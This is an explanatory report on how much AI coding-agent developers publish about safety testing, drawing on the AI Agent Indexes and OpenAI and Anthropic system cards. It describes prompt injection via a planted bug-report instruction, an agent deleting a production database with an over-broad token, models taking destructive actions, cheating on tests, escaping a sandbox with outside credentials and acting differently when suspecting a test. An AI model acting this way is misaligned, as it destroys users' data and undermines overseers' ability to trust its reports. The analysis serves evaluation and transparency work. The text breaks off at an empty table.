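# Public reporting of safety tests for AI coding tools: how much there is, why there is so little, and what norms exist

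## What a coding agent is and what a safety report on one would contain

A coding agent is an AI product that plans several steps of programming work, edits files and runs commands with limited human involvement. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, and the Copilot cloud agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The broader category of coding tools also includes programs that only complete the line a programmer is typing.

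A coding agent works on private code and can run almost any program on a computer, so its developer (the company that makes it) has reason to carry out safety evaluations. These are planned tests of whether the agent does harm, whether an attacker can make it do harm, and whether it exceeds its permissions. Developers publish few of the results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents of all kinds and found that the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer ran no tests or ran them and withheld the results.

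### The parts of a coding agent

A coding agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or run a command on its own, so the software around it carries out the actions that the model's output requests. That software also supplies the model's instructions, keeps the history of the session and enforces the limits. Engineers call it the scaffold or the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Anthropic likewise describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The model and the harness can come from different companies. Cursor, for instance, can run on Claude.

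In a coding agent, the model and the scaffold take turns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's agent. The scaffold combines the programmer's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request from the programmer can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anything a tool returns, such as a source file, a web page or an error message, therefore ends up in the same prompt as the programmer's instructions.

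The most powerful tool is the shell, which runs commands on the computer. Programmers can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an agent to outside services.

Permissions determine which tool calls go through. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* splits them into two layers for Codex. The sandbox limits what a command can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default, the sandbox on a programmer's own machine blocks network access and writing outside the current workspace. One flag, with the alias "yolo", removes both layers, and OpenAI marks it as not recommended. Even with the defaults on, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, according to Bolin, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. More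 generally, *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three tiers of permission: reading only, editing and testing inside an isolated workspace, and full access, which includes the network, credentials, package publishing and destructive file operations.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command that the programmer could run from the terminal, subject to the permission mode. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the programmer can reverse a bad edit, but it cannot undo actions on remote databases or live deployments this way. Some designs restrict the agent more. Ark, the research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), works on a temporary copy of the project, and its model cannot choose the test command because the scaffold always runs the same one.

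The safety layer varies widely between products. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines of code, and its only safety measures are caps on cost and the number of steps. Codex has policy rules, a second model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox for each of three operating systems. Yet the makers of Mini-SWE-Agent report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, in the same range as systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is rough because the scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates, but it still shows that skill at fixing bugs is no evidence about the safety layer.

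### One task from start to finish

Suppose the customer search in a web shop crashes whenever someone types the name O'Brien. A user reports this as an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs), and a programmer assigns it to the Copilot cloud agent. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that the agent then creates its own branch (a separate line of development), opens a draft pull request (proposed changes that people can review before merging) and starts a session in an environment on GitHub's infrastructure. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes this as a temporary environment where the agent can explore the code, change it and run automated tests.

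Inside the session, the steps would resemble those Anthropic lists for the request "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The agent pushes its changes to the branch and updates the pull request's description as it works. GitHub limits each task to one repository (the store of a project's code and its history) and one pull request, and each session to 59 minutes. The agent cannot push directly to the default branch, so a person still decides whether the fix enters the main version of the code.

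### Four failures a test could look for

The O'Brien crash is a classic symptom of a security hole. The shop's code probably pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database command, and the apostrophe breaks the command. An attacker who knows this can type a command instead of a name. An agent could patch that one search field and pass every test, yet leave the same hole in the next field. The shop would then have **insecure code**, which is code that works but is unsafe.

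Researchers have measured this failure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The instructions describe what the code should do without mentioning security, and hidden tests check both function and security. Six leading agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in 25.1%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from an earlier benchmark, SecureVibeBench, where the strongest pairing of agent and model scored 23.8% on 105 tasks in C and C++. Both benchmarks start from vulnerabilities that occurred in real software, so they concentrate on places where mistakes are easy to make, and the share of insecure code in everyday work may well be lower.

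In **prompt injection**, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a stranger could end the bug report about O'Brien with an instruction, invisible on the web page, to copy the shop's passwords into the pull request. If the agent follows it, the stranger has controlled the agent without any access to the shop's systems. GitHub's cloud agent filters out hidden characters for this reason, but the filter doesn't stop instructions written in visible text. OpenAI warns Codex users that network access and web search also expose the agent to prompt injection.

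An agent can also **exceed its authority or destroy data** with no attacker involved. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays an account by Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. He says that on 24 April 2026, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database (the live one, with customers' reservations) and its backups in nine seconds. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but carried broad rights at the cloud provider, and used it to delete a storage volume that nobody had asked it to delete. The provider required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume.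 The agent's later "confession" is more model output and poor evidence of the cause. The token and the missing confirmation step, neither of which is a property of the model, are better clues.

The remaining failure is **help to criminals**, where the person giving the instructions is the attacker. A thief asks a coding agent to write a program that encrypts a hospital's files for ransom, or to break into a website, and the agent does it competently. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot mostly does harm through a person who uses its output, whereas an agent can carry out the break-in itself. A test for this failure has to measure which requests the agent refuses and how much its help adds to what the criminal could do without it.

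A good result on one of these four failures is weak evidence about the other three. For example, an agent that refuses every request for ransomware may still write the O'Brien security hole into a shop's code.

### Kinds of evidence

When a developer calls its product "tested", the word can cover six rather different things.

An internal safety evaluation is a test run by the developer's own staff. They have access to unreleased versions and full logs and can repeat a scenario thousands of times, so they are well placed to measure how often something goes wrong. The weakness is that the company selling the product also chooses the scenarios and decides which figures to publish.

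In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and search for failures. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but usually doesn't show how common it is. A search that finds nothing proves little unless the reader knows how long and how skillfully the team searched.

External testing is testing by an organisation other than the developer, whether paid, unpaid or governmental. It can be an evaluation or a red-teaming exercise. It reduces the conflict of interest, but may not eliminate it if the developer controls access and has a say over publication.

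A penetration test is an authorised attempt by security specialists to break into a system within an agreed scope. It is good at finding weak points in servers, accounts and interfaces. Depending on the scope, it may also test whether a coding agent obeys instructions planted in a bug report, so a reader who does not know the scope cannot tell whether this was tested.

An audit is an independent check of whether a system or company meets stated criteria, and it ends in the auditor's opinion. Its value depends on the criteria, because an auditor can truthfully confirm that a company follows its own testing procedure without disclosing, or even examining, what the tests found.

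A compliance certificate attests that an organisation meets a general standard. Marketing for coding tools often mentions SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. SOC 2 is, strictly, an accountant's report on a service company's controls over security and, optionally, matters such as confidentiality and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A customer can learn useful things from both, such as that the vendor restricts which employees can see customers' code. Neither requires the vendor to measure how often a coding agent leaks that code after reading a malicious issue. Staufer and colleagues nevertheless found that such certificates were more common than tests of the agents themselves, particularly among products for businesses.

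### Levels of disclosure

Developers can report the results of any kind of test in a more or less usable form, or publish nothing at all. In their index of agents, Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed absence, so only "None" means that there was no test.

The next level of disclosure is a statement that testing took place. GitHub writes that it ["undertakes red teaming (testing)"](S9) to understand and improve the safety of its cloud agent, but the document includes no findings.

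From that, a reader learns that someone looked for failures on GitHub's behalf, but not what they found. Disclosure is similarly limited for HubSpot's Breeze, which builds business agents and is not a coding tool. Staufer and colleagues report that the firm PacketLabs carried out a penetration test of Breeze, but they found no published method or results.

The next level of detail is a summary, such as "the agent resisted most injection attempts". This tells the reader that the agent usually resisted, but "most" could mean 51% or 99%. A more detailed report describes what the testers did and under which conditions, and gives the numbers. A reader can then criticise the set-up, but still has to trust that the testers report it correctly. A system card, which is a developer's public report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a released product, can include this much detail or only a summary.

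The highest level of the scale is results that others can reproduce, which requires the tasks, the scoring rules, the exact configuration and continued access to the tested version. The scale measures only openness, so a developer that runs excellent tests but publishes nothing ranks below one that publishes every detail of a weak test.

### The minimum a reader needs

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) includes a template for describing agents that can also serve as a checklist for safety reports. The template covers whether the developer conducted safety evaluations and what the results were. For outside red-teaming, it covers who did the work, their scope, access and methods, and what they concluded. Results for a coding agent need a few more details because the product changes quickly and has many settings.

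- **Version.** The report should name the version of the model and of the scaffold. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start in a mode in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, blocks risky actions. On earlier versions that was the starting mode only on certain subscription plans. "Tested with default settings" therefore describes different products depending on the version and the plan.
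- **Settings.** An injected order to upload a file fails if the sandbox cuts off the network, even when the model follows the order. With the network on, the same model may leak the file.
- **Number of trials.** Models give varying answers to the same prompt. If 20 independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 clean runs the ceiling is about 0.3%.
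- **Attacker's effort.** An attack that works once in 100 attempts looks negligible, but someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The report should state how many tries the attackers had and whether they could adapt after a failure.
- **Outcome.** Testers might count an attack as successful when the model requests the forbidden command, or only when the data leaves the machine. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim, means little until the report defines the aim.
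- **Who tested.** This covers the testers' employer, who paid them, and what access they had.

A report can state all of this in a few lines. In an invented example, the developer's security team tested version 3.2 of a tool with a named model, network access on and approvals at their default settings. The team planted instructions in 100 bug reports and ran the tool on each report ten times. The attackers could rewrite each text up to five times beforehand. In 14 of the 1,000 runs, a dummy password reached the attackers' server. A programmer who keeps network access off can see that the 1.4% rate does not describe her set-up.

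## How much agent developers publish: the two AI Agent Indexes

The AI Agent Index is a public database in which researchers at MIT, Cambridge, Harvard and several other universities record what agent developers disclose. The first edition, by Casper and colleagues, covers 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. The second, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 systems as of a year later. Both teams found plenty of information about what agents can do and little about safety tests.

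Both editions cover AI agents in general. The second includes only three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI), so most of its figures describe other products, such as web browsers with built-in agents and software for automating office work.

### The first edition: 67 systems at the end of 2024

Between August 2024 and January 2025, Casper and colleagues looked for agents using web searches, academic papers, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists. A system qualified if it could work from a loosely specified goal, affect the world with little human mediation, act as if it were pursuing an objective, and plan over many steps. It also had to be open source or deployed as a product, although the team included a few systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3.

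The team left out bare language models, most toolkits for building agents, and systems that handle only a narrow range of tasks. The last exclusion removed some coding tools, including MentatBot and Engine, which only propose solutions to requests in a code repository.

The team drafted an "agent card" for each system, with 33 fields covering its developer, components, guardrails, evaluations and connections to other software. They then sent each draft to the developer for corrections. The response rate was 36%.

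Of the 67 systems, 50 specialised in software engineering or computer use (operating ordinary computer interfaces). Documentation was public for 47 systems (70.1%) and code for 33 (49.3%), but only 13 (19.4%) had a public safety policy. The team found public information on internal safety evaluations for 5 systems (7.5%) and on external ones for 6 (9%). Most of the systems with formal, publicly reported tests came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

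The sample includes both commercial products and research prototypes, and 18 of the 67 systems came from universities, so 7.5% is not the rate for commercial agents. A missing safety report matters less for a prototype with a handful of users than for a product sold to thousands of companies. Casper and colleagues do not break the safety counts down by type of system. If all five systems with internal evaluations were among the 50 for software engineering and computer use, the rate for that group would be 10%, so it can't be higher than that. The maximum for external evaluations is 12%.

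### The second edition: 30 agents at the end of 2025

Staufer and colleagues chose fewer systems and examined each in more depth. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for lists of significant agents, which produced 95 candidates, and compared the result with other databases. They also consulted two experts on the Chinese market. People made the final selection, using three groups of criteria:

- **Agency.** The agent had to complete at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, choose its own tools and cope with vague instructions.
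- **Impact.** One sign of importance was enough. It could be 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars on GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer with a recognised role in the field, for example through inclusion in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of companies that make AI models.
- **Practicality.** The product had to be publicly available, work off the shelf and serve general purposes.

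The result was 12 chat applications with tools (a group that includes the three coding agents), 5 browser agents and 13 agents for businesses.

Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents. Each author took a set of fields and filled them in for every agent, so that the same person judged a given question throughout, and another annotator reviewed every entry. They discussed and settled discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields. They also had GPT-5.2 search the web to find errors in the entries, and a person checked its suggestions.

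The annotators worked from public material such as documentation, websites, demos and papers. They opened accounts where they could, but ran no tests of their own. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code, so Codex's entry would omit any safeguard visible only in its published source code.

On 12 December 2025 the team sent each company its draft entry and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% of the companies replied in any form, down from 36% for the first edition. The 2025 AI Agent Index attributes the fall to the first edition's inclusion of academic groups, which had answered readily. The deadline, just after the year-end holidays, may also have reduced replies. The team received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents, so most entries lack a substantive check by the developer.

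Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries for the 30 agents. The annotators found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). For the other fields, such as price, models and user interface, they found none for 92 of 1,110 entries (about 8%). Agents for businesses had the largest share of empty safety entries (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%).

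Twenty-five agents had no published internal safety results, and the annotators found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. Four agents had a system card that covered the agent itself and not only the model inside it. Of the 13 agents that operate at what the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page calls frontier levels of autonomy, only those four had agent-specific safety evaluations.

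Staufer and colleagues also report that developers had published capability benchmark results for 9 of the 30 agents, often without comparable safety results. They see this as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level safety frameworks but share the evidence selectively. The benchmark count is weak evidence for that, because the difference between nine agents with capability results and five with internal safety results is small, and both groups are minorities. The gap between 56% and 8% of fields empty is better evidence that developers publish less about safety.

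These counts describe only what was published, because "None found" does not confirm an absence. Neither does "None" in the first edition, where Casper and colleagues wrote "None" or "Unknown" whenever they had no information. The University of Cambridge's press release on the second edition, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which is more than the method can show.

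### The entries for three coding agents

Staufer and colleagues' paper includes the full entry for Claude Code. The entries for Codex and Gemini CLI are on the AI Agent Index's *Codex* and *Gemini CLI* pages. The table summarizes what the annotators wrote in the eight safety fields. Opus 4.5 is one of the Claude models that can power Claude Code. A model card is a developer's report on a model.

| Safety field | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
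|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Training to refuse malicious instructions; classifiers that flag possible injections; approval before edits and commands | Safety training of the model; monitoring and enforcement against misuse | Limits on what tools can do without approval; a restricted mode for untrusted folders |
| Sandboxing | Optional sandbox for shell commands; writing only in the starting folder and its subfolders | On by default, specific to each operating system | Sandbox restrictions on all tools |
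| Risks evaluated | Agentic misuse, in the Opus 4.5 system card | Cyberattacks; data destruction; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Reference to model cards |
| Internal safety evaluations | The same section of the Opus 4.5 card | A Codex addendum to a system card | Reference to model cards |
| Third-party testing | A red-teaming benchmark from the company Gray Swan, in the Opus 4.5 card | Tests by the company Irregular of vulnerability research and exploitation, simulated network attacks, and evasion | None found |
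| Capability benchmarks | Opus 4.5 card | Addendum and system card | Reference to model cards |
| Bug bounty or disclosure programme | Yes | None found | Yes |
| Known incidents | An espionage campaign | None found | None found |

Codex and Gemini CLI both have text in six of the eight fields, but the content of their entries differs greatly. The Codex entry refers to a document about Codex and to an outside tester with a stated scope. The Gemini CLI entry refers to reports on the underlying models, and the annotators found no outside test. Under their guide, tests of a model alone do not count as tests of an agent unless the developer puts them in context, but the annotators evidently accepted a reference to such tests as enough to fill the field.

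Casper and colleagues chose not to score developers in the first AI Agent Index, partly because a company could improve its score with perfunctory disclosures.

Claude Code is the only one of the 30 agents with information in all eight fields. One of those fields covers known incidents. Anthropic reported that in September 2025 it detected a campaign in which attackers manipulated Claude Code into attempting to break into about thirty targets. It assessed that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The incidents field is empty for an agent with no known incidents, so an agent's count of filled fields can rise when an incident becomes public. Claude Code's count reflects both the incident and Anthropic's decision to disclose it.

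Similarly, one of the eight safety fields covers capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs rather than how safe it is.

Outside the safety fields, the three entries differ in autonomy and in access to source code, both of which matter to a tester. The annotators rated each agent's autonomy on a five-level scale, from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Codex and Gemini CLI range from level 1 to 3. Claude Code goes up to level 4 because it can carry out several steps without approval when the user turns on automatic acceptance. The scaffolds of Codex and Gemini CLI are open source, so outsiders can inspect them, but the annotators list Claude Code as closed source.

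The company-level fields give more information about policies and compliance than about testing. Each entry names a general safety policy: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and, for Google, its AI principles and the guidelines for the Gemini app. The entry for Claude Code also lists six compliance standards, including SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. For Codex, the annotator was unsure whether OpenAI's certificates cover it separately. For Gemini CLI, the annotator suspected, but was not sure, that Google's certificates apply to the business versions of Gemini.

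Disclosure can also vary between one company's products, so a thorough report on one doesn't mean the company has published anything about another. The AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise* page, which covers Google's agent platform for businesses, lists "None found" for both sandboxing and the risks evaluated.

### Counts that disagree

Some of the figures in the second edition do not fit together. The raw entries explain part of this.

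**Third-party testing.** Of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues list three with documented third-party testing (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) and 23 with no information, which leaves four unaccounted for. Claude Code is probably one of them, because its third-party testing field contains the Gray Swan benchmark but it isn't listed among the three. HubSpot's Breeze may be another, because Staufer and colleagues know of a penetration test but found no results. If this reading is right, the 23 agents have nothing in the field, and the three are those whose outside tests satisfied Staufer and colleagues. Between 3 and 7 agents had some public trace of outside testing, depending on how strict one is.

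**System cards.** In most places, the paper counts four agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One case study mentions only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The raw entries don't support either list well. For Claude Code, the annotators cite only the system card of the model Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is itself a model, and the annotators use the report on it to fill in fields of the AI Agent Index entry for the Gemini chatbot. Four is best read as a generous count, since only ChatGPT Agent and Codex clearly qualify if the document has to be about the indexed product itself.

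The total of 135 empty fields also conflicts with the counts in the paper's text. According to the text, information is missing on guardrails for 9 agents, sandboxing for 21, internal results for 25, third-party testing for 23, capability benchmarks for 21, a bug bounty or disclosure programme for 12, and known incidents for 22. These add up to 133, which leaves only two agents that could lack information on which risks the developer evaluated. That is hard to believe when 25 have no disclosed internal results. The likely explanation is that any relevant text counts as filling a field, as in the Gemini CLI entry, while the counts in the text use a stricter standard. If so, the 56% share understates how often useful information is missing.

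The paper names eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns, including Claude Code, ChatGPT and Perplexity's browser Comet. Cambridge's press release of 20 February 2026 gives five. The release also gives a total of 198 empty fields, compared with 227 in the paper, and slightly different shares of empty safety fields for each type of agent. Its figure of 64% for browser agents is impossible with five agents and eight fields each, because 25 out of 40 is 62.5% and 26 out of 40 is 65%. The release probably used an earlier version of the data that grouped the agents differently, though this is unconfirmed. The main findings on internal results, third-party testing and system cards are the same in both.

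These discrepancies don't reverse the general picture, but they make a difference of two or three agents weak evidence, especially since each agent is 3.3% of the sample.

### What the Indexes leave open about coding tools

The second edition left out most coding tools, presumably because it required agents to serve general purposes. Staufer and colleagues name GitHub Copilot as an example of a product that is too narrow. Their list of candidates also contains Cursor, Devin, Windsurf, Cline, Replit Agent, Amazon's Kiro and Google's Jules, none of which is among the final 30.

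The second edition makes a fine distinction between the tools it includes and those it leaves out. It includes Claude Code because it can do general work by writing and running code, but leaves out Cursor, which can also run commands. The second edition therefore doesn't directly report what the makers of Cursor or Copilot publish.

The three coding agents that qualified are also unusual because their developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make their own models. Such companies published the most about safety in both editions. Many of the excluded tools run on other companies' models. So do most of the agents for businesses, which had the highest share of empty safety fields. This suggests that the typical coding tool comes with less public safety information than Claude Code or Codex, but that is an extrapolation from other kinds of product, and a count limited to coding tools could prove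 it wrong.

The first edition covers far more software for programmers, but it describes the market at the end of 2024, before Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released the three agents in the table. Its figure of 50 systems also combines coding with computer use.

The share of systems with internal safety results rose from 7.5% in the first edition to 17% (5 of 30) in the second, and the share with a safety policy or framework rose from 19% to 50%. These increases don't necessarily show progress, because the second edition selected for well-known products and valuable companies, and large companies already accounted for most of the published tests in 2024. Dropping small developers and university projects would have raised both percentages even if no company had published anything new.

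The questions also changed. Only 9 fields stayed the same, while 16 were new and 16 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones. Measuring a trend would require applying the same definitions at both dates to the products that appear in both editions.

The entries also go out of date quickly. According to the software directory Terminal Trove's *Gemini CLI* page, Google is replacing that tool with Antigravity CLI and planned to shut off Gemini CLI for free, Pro and Ultra accounts on 18 June 2026. The Index accepts corrections through a feedback form, but in June 2026 the newest edition on the project's home page still described the end of 2025.

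## What companies that make both the model and the tool publish

OpenAI makes both Codex and the models it runs on, and Anthropic does the same for Claude Code. Their safety reports are among the most detailed for coding agents. Both companies publish a system card with each major model, and Anthropic has also published tests of Claude Code's permission system. But only part of each card concerns coding, and that part rarely shows how the tool performs with the protections programmers normally leave on.

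### OpenAI's cards for Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a model for long programming tasks. The card includes tests that OpenAI developed itself for three failures that matter in a coding agent.

OpenAI's policy experts put together a set of malware-related requests to test whether the model helps criminals. The model refused all of them, while an earlier Codex model, codex-1, refused 98%.

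OpenAI built a set of prompt injection attacks for the Codex environment. The model ignored all of them, while GPT-5-Codex ignored 98%. The examples in the card are fairly harmless. One kind of attack is meant to stop the current task, and another to make the model print a set phrase in a later step. OpenAI lists leaked code, backdoors and deleted files as possible consequences of a successful injection, but the card has no separate score for them, so a reader can't tell whether the test covered them.

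The weakest result is on avoiding the destruction of users' work. OpenAI found that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the session, so in training it simulated a user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75 on a test of whether the model preserves such edits and avoids destructive actions, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. If the score is the share of runs without a destructive action, a quarter of runs still included one. The rate in everyday sessions may be lower, because OpenAI built the test around a situation it knew to be difficult.

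The card doesn't give the number of trials, the network settings or the approval settings for any of these tests. OpenAI does give such numbers elsewhere in the card, such as the 350 virology questions and 108 laboratory protocol questions in its biology tests. The tests of coding risks take up about three pages, while the assessment of dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research runs from page 9 to at least page 26. None of the tests in the card measures how often the model writes insecure code.

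OpenAI describes the sandbox in some detail but reports no test of it. The built-in Windows sandbox was still experimental in November 2025, but by the time of OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Codex ran commands in a sandbox by default on Windows too. The system cards from these two dates show that the protection improved, but not how much it reduced harm.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% to 93.3%, so the share of unacceptable answers doubled, from 3.3% to 6.7%, although it is hard to rule out chance without the number of prompts. OpenAI considered the decline acceptable because it did not expect people to use the model for conversation. That reason is only partly convincing, since an attacker can also put a jailbreak into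 a request to a coding agent.

The section on model-specific risks in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, from February 2026, covers only destructive actions and no longer includes the tables on malware requests and prompt injection. The score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.88, according to OwnYourAI's copy of the card's table. OpenAI had also added instructions to the terminal version of Codex so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user. The gain could come from those instructions, the training, or both.

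Much of the GPT-5.3-Codex card concerns hacking ability, because this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The card is specific about how OpenAI tested this ability. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, three times each, without showing the model the applications' source code. The model scored 90%. The benchmark measures what the model could do for an attacker, so a high score is not evidence that the model is safe.

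Codex now also runs general-purpose models, so some of the relevant results now appear in those models' system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has sections on prompt injection and accidental data destruction. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports better resistance to direct injection, where the attack is in the user's own message. With indirect injection, such as a poisoned bug report, safety still depended on the permissions and controls around the model.

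According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's June 2026 preview card for GPT-5.6 also warned about unauthorised destructive actions, which it classified as severity 3 misalignment, and users later reported that the model had deleted their files. Vaughan adds that all the reported deletions happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox. User reports can't show how often deletions happen, but they suggest that a score for the model alone is of limited use to someone choosing a permission mode. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the GPT-5.6 results describe an older generation.

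### How to read a perfect score

A score of 1 means the testers saw no failures, but how reassuring that is depends on the number of trials. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of passing 100 independent trials in a row. By the usual 95% standard, zero failures in 100 trials therefore still allows a true failure rate as high as about 3%.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit r on the failure rate solves (1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/n when n is large. The limit is about 10% after 30 trials without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. OpenAI's card does not give the number of malware requests in its test set, so the set could be either size.

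This calculation also assumes that future requests resemble those in the test. A criminal who gets a refusal will probably reword the request, and more trials with the original wording won't show whether the new wording would also be refused.

### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic runs some of its model tests inside Claude Code, which is closer to testing the product itself. The results can differ considerably from those of tests run outside it. The news article *Anthropic's new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle* describes two results from the card for Opus 4.5. In a general test of agentic coding, the model refused all 150 malicious requests, which is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 2%. It did worse in Claude Code, where the requests included malware and code for attacks that overload websites.

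Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) covers a newer model, also tested in Claude Code. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks (dual-use tasks are useful to both defenders and attackers), and it refused malicious requests least often. These two findings may well have the same cause, because a request to find a security flaw can look the same whoever makes it.

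Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection evaluation that Anthropic reports. Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. The card's executive summary compares the models without giving rates, so readers can't tell from it whether the model with the lowest refusal rate in a group refused 95% of the time or 50%.

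Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. This is a sensible way to learn what the model does if those safeguards fail, but it can't measure how many malicious requests succeed in the product people use.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports how often models took destructive actions. According to a summary by hugobowne in *Claude Code*, the rate in Claude Code settings was 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic used "prefill", in which testers write the beginning of the model's output and the model continues from there. This can lead a model into behaviour it would rarely begin by itself, so the comparison between the two models is more informative than either rate.

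The same card reports a test on programming problems that the model could not solve honestly. Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5% of cases, or 20% when instructed not to. For the older Opus 4.6, the rates were 45% and 37.5%. One added instruction almost halved Mythos Preview's rate, so a report on such a test needs to include the instructions. The test used a scaffold with tools similar to Claude Code's, not Claude Code itself.

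Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. The result most relevant to coding agents comes from a test of more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

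The drop from 21% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance, but it might not carry over fully to real work. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same test, about the same as Mythos 5.2.

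In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that the card for the 5.2 models also has a section on whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries (collections of ready-made code that programmers download). He also says that METR, one of the outside testers, worked with an early version that was better at AI research than the released model.

Anthropic runs most of the tests in its system cards itself, increasingly with help from the models being tested. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used Opus 4.6, through Claude Code, to debug the software for evaluating the same model and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way, though it did not believe this had happened to a significant degree.

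### Tests of Claude Code's permission system

Anthropic's most detailed results on the finished tool are in two articles outside the system cards. Both are about auto mode, in which Claude Code works without asking for approval at each step. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the two safeguards that replace the programmer's approval. A probe scans the files, web pages and other content that tools return, and adds a warning if something looks like a planted instruction. A classifier then reviews risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the requested actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the decision.

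Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds tests from the months before auto mode became the default on several subscription plans. The table combines the main results from both articles.

| Test | Trials | Result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
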